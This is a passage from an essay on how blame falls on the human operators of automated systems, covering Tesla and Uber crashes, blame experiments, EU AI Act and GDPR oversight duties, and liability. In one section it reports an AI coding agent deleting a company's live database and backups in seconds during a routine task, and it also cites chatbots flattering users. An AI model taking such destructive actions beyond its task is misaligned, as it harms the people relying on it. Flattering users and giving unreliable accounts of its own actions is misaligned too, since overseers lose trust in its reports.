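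Vasquez could have looked at the road, so she was not blameless in the way Elish's term might suggest. But she had no say over the braking delay, the disabling of Volvo's automatic emergency braking or the lack of a second operator, and nobody faced criminal charges for those. Uber did settle with Herzberg's family and lost its permission to test in Arizona.

### When the machine takes the blame

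The Therac-25 radiation machine is Elish's counterexample. If a technician quickly typed commands in a certain wrong order, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it hadn't, so the technician would give the dose again. In June 1986, a New York Times headline attributed the overdoses to a "computer mistake", and patients and families sued the manufacturer.

Elish compares the cases and suggests that a moral crumple zone is likely to form when the event gets wide publicity before anyone has established the cause, the operator appears to have had a chance to act, and the machine works as its designers intended. The table applies these conditions to the four accidents.

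| Accident | What the operator could tell | Did the machine work as designed? | Where news coverage put the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | That something was wrong, but not what | Yes, apart from a jammed valve | The operators |
| Air France 447 | Enough to recover, among confusing warnings | Yes, once the sensors had frozen | The pilots |
| Tempe | What was on the road, but not that the software had misjudged it | Partly; Uber had chosen to delay braking | Uber at first, then the driver |
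| Therac-25 | Nothing, unless a patient felt pain | No | The computer |

The condition about publicity fits Air France 447 poorly. Searchers found the flight recorders only in 2011, and CNN's story about the pilots followed the final report in July 2012, three years after the crash, when journalists had a full list of causes to choose from. What the operator appeared able to do seems to matter more than how soon the publicity came, although four accidents are too few to separate these conditions.

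Elish applies the idea to bystanders too. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published accident records for its self-driving cars and attributed all but one of the collisions to human drivers. Many were rear-end collisions, which may just be common in slow traffic. Or the cars may have braked when other drivers didn't expect it, in which case the drivers behind took the blame for a misunderstanding that Google's software had helped to cause.

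### Experiments on blame

Real accidents differ in too many ways to show whether people are biased against operators, but experiments can hold everything constant except who made the mistake. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) had participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian. Either a human or a machine drives the car, while the other monitors and can override. Participants rated the blame and causal responsibility of the human, and of the car or its maker, on a 100-point scale.

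In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the monitor wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whoever made the mistake, with no reliable difference between person and machine. In the other stories, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the monitor fails to step in, so both make a mistake. Participants then rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies.

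The gap arose because people judged a machine less harshly when it had a human partner. A machine driver scored 57.2 with a human monitor and 68 with a machine monitor, although it did the same thing in both cases. In the second study, the machine driver scored 59.5 with a human monitor, compared with 75.6 for a fully automated car.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. In three later studies, it was 3.6, 10.7 and 2.6 points, and the smallest came from the largest sample, 2,000 people. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient towards faulty machines, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed instead. A gap of 17 points would support this warning far better than a gap of 3.

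These stories also leave out the part of Elish's definition that says the person blamed had little control. The human and the machine had similar opportunities to save the pedestrian, so the studies measure how people judge two comparable mistakes.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 paper, reports two experiments with 780 participants. In its stories, a hospital's AI system gives a patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it, and the hospital's board.

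In the first experiment, 260 people read that the nurse had to approve each decision (in the loop), could intervene when necessary (on the loop), or had no control once the system was running (out of the loop). They rated the nurse's responsibility almost the same in the first two cases. Only putting the nurse out of the loop made a very large difference, of more than 1.39 standard deviations.

A person on the loop can have much less control than a person in it. A nurse who has to approve every decision at least sees every patient's file, while a nurse who only monitors decisions and may intervene might be watching forty patients at once. If these results carry over to real cases, a hospital could switch its nurses from approving decisions to monitoring them and give each nurse more patients, and the public would still blame the nurses as much as before for each death they failed to prevent.

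The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but did not hold the nurse any less responsible. The increases were modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board. Participants therefore did not treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided among those involved.

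### A jury divides the fault

Jurors in many American injury cases have to treat fault as a fixed amount, because the court asks them for percentages that add up to 100. In Benavides v. Tesla, a Miami jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla, which made the software that was steering.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

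McGee settled with the victims separately and admitted that he had been distracted, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a driver who ignored the car's warnings to pay attention got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, one of them on the fatal drive. This record counts against him, but also against Tesla, because a driver could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive. An expert for the victims said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

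In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, as Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) reports. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which exist to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. The jury assigned most of the fault to the human, as the experiments would predict, but Tesla's total bill of about $243 million was far larger than McGee's share of the compensation, which would have been about $86 million.

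The verdict may still be overturned. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026), but Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the limit were based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $129 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that filed a brief in the case, lists the appeal as pending.

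Another brief uses the driver's share of the fault to defend the company. In the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), one of the group's lawyers argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But how much a company contributed to a crash and how badly it behaved are separate questions. A bar that knowingly serves a drunk driver may have only a small share of the fault for a crash and still have acted recklessly. Whether Tesla's conduct deserves punishment depends on what the company knew and how it sold Autopilot.

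Elish had noticed the contradiction in Tesla's message years earlier. When the company released its automatic steering in 2015, Elon Musk said that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel but could not "abdicate responsibility". Tesla also proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change by using the turn signal, which would formally make every lane change the driver's decision.

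One verdict does not establish a trend, and Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. Prosecutors have also charged drivers. Billeaud mentions a man charged with vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla, on Autopilot, ran a red light in California in 2019 and killed two people.

### A reading list and a deleted database

In cases involving generative AI, the people nearest the machine have reacted in opposite ways. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of them did not exist, including *Tidewater Dreams*, a novel attributed to Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same list. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had compiled it with an AI tool and had not checked the result. He told the news site 404 Media that the error was "on me 100 percent", and King Features, the syndicate that had sold the supplement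 to the newspapers, stopped working with him.

Buscaglia had plenty of control, since looking up 15 titles takes a few minutes. King Features and two newspapers also had control, and none of them caught the error. About a fifth of the Sun-Times's staff had taken buyouts that spring. When a writer accepts all the blame, a publisher can more easily avoid explaining why no editor read the page. Buscaglia deserved blame, but the case resembles a moral crumple zone because blaming him drew attention away from checks that had disappeared.

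In April 2026, Jeremy Crane, the user of an AI agent, refused the blame after it deleted his company's live database. Crane runs PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database in about nine seconds during a routine task, as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports. The disruption lasted 30 hours, and the data was later restored. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on social media by lifeof_jer, Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". He meant Cursor and Railway, the hosting company whose system had deleted the data and its backups on a single command.

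The account may be right about the suppliers, but it isn't neutral. AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane*, an entry in a public register of AI failures, lists Crane as the deployer and notes that the agent reportedly used an access token with broad permissions. Whoever issued that token, stored it or let the agent reach it had some control over the outcome. The agent's "confession" isn't good evidence of what went wrong either, since an agent's explanation may not match the cause.

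The two men's positions may explain the difference. Buscaglia depended on clients for work and had broken an obvious rule of the job. Crane owned the business, had no boss to blame him, and could reach millions of readers within a day. If position matters this much, most of the people who become moral crumple zones will be employees and contractors, who risk their income if they publicly criticise the system they work with.

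### Whether the pattern is general

Elish chose accidents to illustrate an idea rather than sampling them, so they can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. Elish acknowledges this, and includes Therac-25 because it doesn't fit the idea. The evidence about public opinion is also mostly a few headlines, while the official reports on the same accidents listed several causes.

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are another exception. After the first, in 2018, some commentators faulted the pilots. After the second, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. The only person prosecutors put on trial was Mark Forkner, a technical pilot at Boeing rather than an executive, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing took most of the blame, but only after the second crash made it hard to believe that the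 first crew was the problem.

To find out how common the pattern is, researchers could take every accident in a register over ten years. One group of experts would rate how much control each party had, without seeing the press coverage, and another would record whom the press and the courts blamed. If the concept is right, operators' share of the blame will exceed their share of control, and by a wider margin where the machine worked as designed.

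Such a study would also help address the objection that operators are sometimes at fault. Vasquez was watching a screen instead of the road, and McGee had ignored 23 sets of warnings. Their defenders can point out that supervising a reliable machine makes people inattentive. Uber's records support this to some extent, because occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 other safety drivers breaking the rule on phones. Finding that many violations with so little checking suggests that the job was badly designed, as well as that the employee was careless.

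A careless employee can still be at fault for a predictable failure, and many safety drivers presumably did watch the road. The more defensible version of Elish's complaint is that people stop asking questions once they have found the operator's mistake. On this view, the injustice, if there was one, lay in treating Vasquez's conviction as a full account of why Herzberg died, not in the conviction itself.

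### Making the cheapest preventer pay

Blaming the operator can have good effects even when it is not quite fair. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, now known as the least-cost avoider. This is often the person nearest the harm. A driver can easily look up from a phone, while a manufacturer might need years to make a car that never needs a driver to look up.

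Suppose an insurance office makes ten wrong payments a year, each costing 10,000 dollars. Employees could prevent nine of them by opening the photographs, which would take 5,000 dollars' worth of their time. Redesigning the agents to prevent the same nine would cost 60,000 dollars. Holding employees responsible for photographs they didn't open would then save the office 90,000 dollars in wrong payments, at a cost of 5,000 dollars in employee time.

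Now suppose the errors come from weather data that employees can't see. The office still makes ten wrong payments, however much they fear dismissal. Redesigning the agents would still be worthwhile, since it costs 60,000 dollars and saves 90,000, but a company that can pass the cost of the errors to its employees or customers has no reason to do it. Liability reduces harm only if the person who bears it can affect the risk. An operator in a true moral crumple zone has little control by definition, so Calabresi's argument favours holding the designer liable and gives no support for blaming the operator.

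The Tempe crash falls between these two cases. Looking at the road is easy at any given moment, but Uber needed about 250 safety drivers in Tempe to do it for whole shifts, month after month, and people can't reliably keep watch over a machine that seldom fails. The drivers already faced dismissal for using a phone. Further threats would probably have had less effect than the changes Uber made within nine months of the crash. It altered its radar so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, ended the one-second delay, put a second person back in the car, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash.

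Operators are also poor targets for liability because most can't pay. Someone with $20,000 in savings has no more to lose in court from a $10 million disaster than from a $20,000 one. And an employee who gets into trouble for approving bad claims, but never for refusing good ones, has a reason to refuse good claims. The law doesn't have to choose between the operator and the company, because a company can discipline a careless operator and still be liable for its system's design. Calabresi's argument is about who should pay, and that may not be the party who deserves blame.

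### Workers whose warnings go unheeded

The idea extends to people who saw the danger and reported it. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut off the emergency water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged the company to warn its customers against cutting off the water. The advice had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island when they made the same mistake. The Information later reported that Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, had emailed executives five days before the Tempe crash to say that the test cars were routinely getting into accidents.

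A worker's warning changes who is to blame, because managers who receive it can no longer say they didn't know, but in practice it may not protect the worker. From 1999, the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, that sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. The subpostmasters who ran these branches were responsible for shortfalls under their contracts. Many phoned the helpline to report the errors, and staff told some of them that nobody else had the problem. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, largely on the system's figures, and Parliament did not overturn most of those convictions until 2024.

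Reporting a fault can even make an operator's position worse. A safety driver who complains in writing that one person can't do two people's work, and then keeps driving, has created a record that they knew of the risk. To avoid that, they would have to refuse the shift, which many employees can't afford.

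## Legal duties to keep a person in the loop

An employee who warns that a job can't be done properly is in a stronger position if the law requires the employer to make it possible. Two European Union laws impose duties of this kind. The AI Act (2024) requires companies to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. Lawmakers wrote both laws mainly to protect the people the systems affect, so any protection for operators is a side effect.

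### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the Act covers the systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025), these include systems for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 would not cover Allianz's food claims even in Europe, because the only insurance on the Act's list is life and health insurance. If a bank bought an AI system to assess loan applications, Article 14 would apply, and the Act would call the company that developed the system the provider and the bank the deployer.

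The European Commission's online edition of *Article 14* lists five things that the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Overseers must be able to | For a loan officer, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that it scores freelancers poorly, and noticing that refusals have doubled since Monday |
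| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that a recommended refusal makes an application look worse |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether "72" is a probability of repayment or a rank |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Granting a loan that the system would refuse |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halting it and passing the waiting applications to colleagues |

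The list does not require a person to approve each decision, so a loan officer who is only on the loop could satisfy it. It also concerns the machine's behaviour more than the results of its decisions. An officer could have all five abilities without knowing that the bank has almost stopped lending in one district.

The duty on automation bias is the easiest to meet without reducing that bias. It requires awareness, so a provider might comply with one sentence in the manual. But experiments have found that telling people to be careful doesn't reliably stop them from following wrong advice.

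The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds little if the same blurred photograph misleads both people. National or EU law can also exempt the police and border authorities on the grounds that the double check is disproportionate, although a false match can do great damage when these authorities act on it.

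### Provider and deployer

The provider must decide on oversight measures before selling the system. It can build them in or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, adds that where appropriate the system should have limits that it can't override.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the bank. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk even in normal use, it must tell the provider and the authorities, and stop using it. It must also tell loan applicants that it is using the system on them.

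In a 2026 chapter on Article 14, legal scholar Melanie Fink sorts the Act's requirements by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment (summarised in Leiden University, 2026). An employer can most easily undermine the first two through the working environment. For example, a trained officer with full power to override the system can't use that training or power if the bank assigns them 200 applications a day. Whether such a quota breaks the law may depend on whether "necessary support" includes enough time, which the Act doesn't specify.

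The effect of these duties also depends heavily on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance* describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the system has a stop button, but only an experiment can show whether people press it when they should.

None of these duties binds the bank yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that delayed them. The law was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now has the rules applying from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into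 regulated products, such as medical devices. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write down how providers can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The bank already has a weaker duty to take measures to support staff in learning about the AI they use.

### Token approval under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes the right.

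A company may fully automate a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

Under the GDPR, a person who takes a real part in a decision before it is final keeps that decision outside Article 22, while a person who is available afterwards helps to make a fully automated decision lawful.

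Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person who does nothing. European data protection authorities anticipated this in 2018 guidelines, which the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

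AEPD turns this into tests that an inspector could apply: whether the reviewer can alter the outcome, has the training to judge it, can disagree without being penalised by the employer, and has the information and time to do so before the decision takes effect. AEPD's example of an impossible job is reviewing 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, which means reading about 21 pages a minute. An employee who has time to properly check only 80 of 200 actions fails the time test for the other 120. If those 120 actions significantly affect customers, the employer needs one of the three exceptions, even if the log shows that the employee approved them.

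### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept secret which pieces of information it used and how it weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

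According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the obligations of Article 22 then fall on the credit agency, not just the lender.

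The court's main reason was that the applicant would otherwise have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. By splitting the work, the two companies could have avoided a duty to explain that either would have had if it had done everything itself.

Under the ruling, a score's influence on the decision matters more than whether somebody signs afterwards, but the court didn't say how strong that influence has to be. Refusing nearly everyone with a low score is clearly enough, while refusing 70% of them may not be.

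The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in a separate bill from the one that delayed the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop this change.

### Green's objection

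In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules like these rest on the untested assumption that people can do what the rules require. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

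Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover most of the controversial cases, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision. Green argues that giving officials discretion is no better a safeguard, because they often use it badly. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges have departed from risk scores mainly to detain people whose scores supported release, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

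The policies that require "meaningful" oversight don't define the term, but they imply that the overseer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the evidence. Green finds that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and that seeing a model's inner workings can make people worse at spotting its errors. People also give more weight to whatever the algorithm measures, without noticing.

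Green also concludes that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it does harm by making bad systems look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for instance, had doubts about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. In 2016, it still allowed judges to consult the program in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed it anyway. But the program is useful only if its scores are allowed to change sentences, and in that case all the court's original doubts apply.

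The rules can also shift blame onto the people overseeing a system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, called the investigative work "sloppy". The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to use the system. The AI Act could have a similar effect. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that when something goes wrong, it will matter how closely overseers followed the provider's instructions. A provider may therefore write demanding instructions to protect itself from blame.

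Green's evidence of human failure is strong when people second-guess a prediction using the same information the algorithm had, but less conclusive for other tasks. Green mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and human review also seems to have reduced Michigan's false fraud findings. Calling an override harmful assumes that the official's goal is the one the algorithm was designed for. A judge who detains more people may be predicting badly or weighing something the score leaves out.

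The claim about legitimacy, that oversight rules let bad systems through, is harder to establish because it requires showing that governments would have rejected those systems without the rules. The Wisconsin judgment is evidence that one court would have done so. But an agency that wants to save money might have bought the software anyway, and then even a mediocre reviewer would be better than none.

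Green adds that even perfect oversight would be a problem, because it would make unjust uses, such as mass surveillance, harder to oppose. That is true, but any effective safeguard, including the one Green proposes, makes a system easier to defend.

### Proof before deployment

Green proposes instead that before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it must publish a report explaining why it should use one at all. The proposal would ban some uses outright. For the rest, whether the use is justified would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

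If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software should do most or all of the deciding, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm may assist only if experiments show it improves their decisions.

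If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show beforehand that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, then on the officials who would use it, and monitoring it after it goes live. The public or an elected body must then approve the report. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

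Green would require an agency to show that real people succeed at oversight. This is a much heavier requirement than Article 14, which requires the provider to make oversight possible.

How feasible that is depends on how common errors are. Suppose an algorithm alone is wrong in 10% of cases, and an agency hopes that adding a reviewer reduces this to 8%. To detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 3,200 cases with a reviewer and 3,200 without. If the error rates were 1% and 0.8%, it would need about 35,000 of each. A national welfare office could run the first test and perhaps the second, but a small town could run neither and would have to rely on planted errors or other towns' results. The proposal also has no obvious equivalent for a private bank, which has no voters to approve its report.

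### What oversight provides besides accuracy

Oversight duties can be worth having even if overseers catch few errors. They can give people affected by a decision someone to complain to, a chance to be heard before or after it is made, and an official or employee who has to deal with their case. These correspond to the dignitary, justificatory and accountability roles that Crootof and colleagues distinguish. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) warns that people may not even know that software has made a decision about them, which leaves them with little power against whoever runs it. It also cautions that adding a person isn't enough.

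Green has two objections to relying on appeals. Appeals put the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know their rights or can't wait for a ruling. And the official who hears the appeal may be no better than other officials at judging an algorithm.

The second objection gives too little weight to the new information an appeal can bring. An officer who rechecks a credit score has the same file as before, but an applicant who appeals can point out something that may not be in any file, such as that the unpaid debt belongs to someone with the same name. The officer can then check a letter from the creditor instead of having to judge the algorithm. This works only if applicants can find out what counted against them, so the right to an explanation in the SCHUFA case matters at least as much as the right to human review.

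The first objection still holds. If a bank wrongly refuses 200 people and ten of them appeal, even a perfect appeals officer corrects only 5% of the errors. The defence therefore justifies having an appeals officer, but it doesn't justify using a less accurate system because there is one. An organisation that relies on this defence should also measure, for example, how many people knew they could appeal, how long they waited and how often new facts changed the result.

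### Oversight as relations between people

Green and the AI Act both concentrate on one person facing one machine. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on the relationships that the professionals who use a system have with one another, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect. Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing arises from networks of interaction rather than being something an individual simply possesses.

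AI can weaken these networks. A precise-looking risk score or a fluent answer may make a professional less likely to ask a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. Someone who gets used to this affirmation may become less willing to hear a colleague's criticism, and so less likely to learn that they have missed something.

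Professionals and developers also need each other, because neither knows enough alone. A loan officer may notice that the system keeps refusing seasonal workers, and a developer can find out why. If they never talk, the officer keeps overriding the same mistake and the developer never learns of it.

Banks's account fits lending well. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that several people, including front-desk staff and risk analysts, usually take part in a bank's credit decisions, so no one person is the human in the loop. If Banks is right, two lenders could buy the same system, train their staff the same way and still oversee it very differently.

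Banks's essay doesn't test that prediction, though it could be tested, and the 49% figure describes chatbots' flattery rather than the decline of an office. Talking to colleagues can also spread mistakes. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a facial recognition match separately so that one doesn't simply follow the other. People can judge independently and still talk to colleagues if they write down their own judgement before discussing it, but their employer has to allow time for this.

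### Who bears the cost of failure

These approaches differ in who bears the consequences of failure. The table compares them for a system that a company or agency buys from an outside maker.

| Approach | Operator | Deployer | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No fine for the individual employee, but may take the blame for ignoring instructions | Fines for assigning people without the skill, authority or support | Fines for a system that people can't oversee |
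| GDPR, Article 22 | Little, since the duties fall on the organisation | Fines and compensation if human involvement was a token | The same, if it supplies scores that customers draw strongly on |
| Green's institutional oversight | Less blame, because attention moves to the decision to use the system | Leaders answer for the justification they published | Loses the sale if the tests fail |
| Banks's relational account | Time and effort to consult others | Pays for that time | Pays for developers to work with users |

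In practice, users bear more of the burden of oversight than the legal texts suggest. Mitchell and colleagues observe that overseeing AI agents should be a joint effort but currently falls almost entirely on users, who are told on screen to double-check everything but are not given the means to do so.

Makers will face more claims under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover the loss from a wrongly refused loan, so the applicant still has to rely on data protection or discrimination law.

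Applicants bear the loss from a bad decision unless they claim compensation. If few of them claim, the bank may save money by skipping careful review, even where the review would prevent more harm than it costs. Fines can make up for the missing claims, but only if a regulator finds out that the bank skipped the review.

An insurer could take over some of these costs from the deployer or the maker. If it charged every bank the same premium, banks would have less reason to oversee the system well. It could instead send false scores through each bank's process and charge more to banks where nobody noticed them. It would then be privately demanding much of the evidence that Green wants agencies to publish. But insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, and applicants who never learn that their scores were wrong don't file claims.
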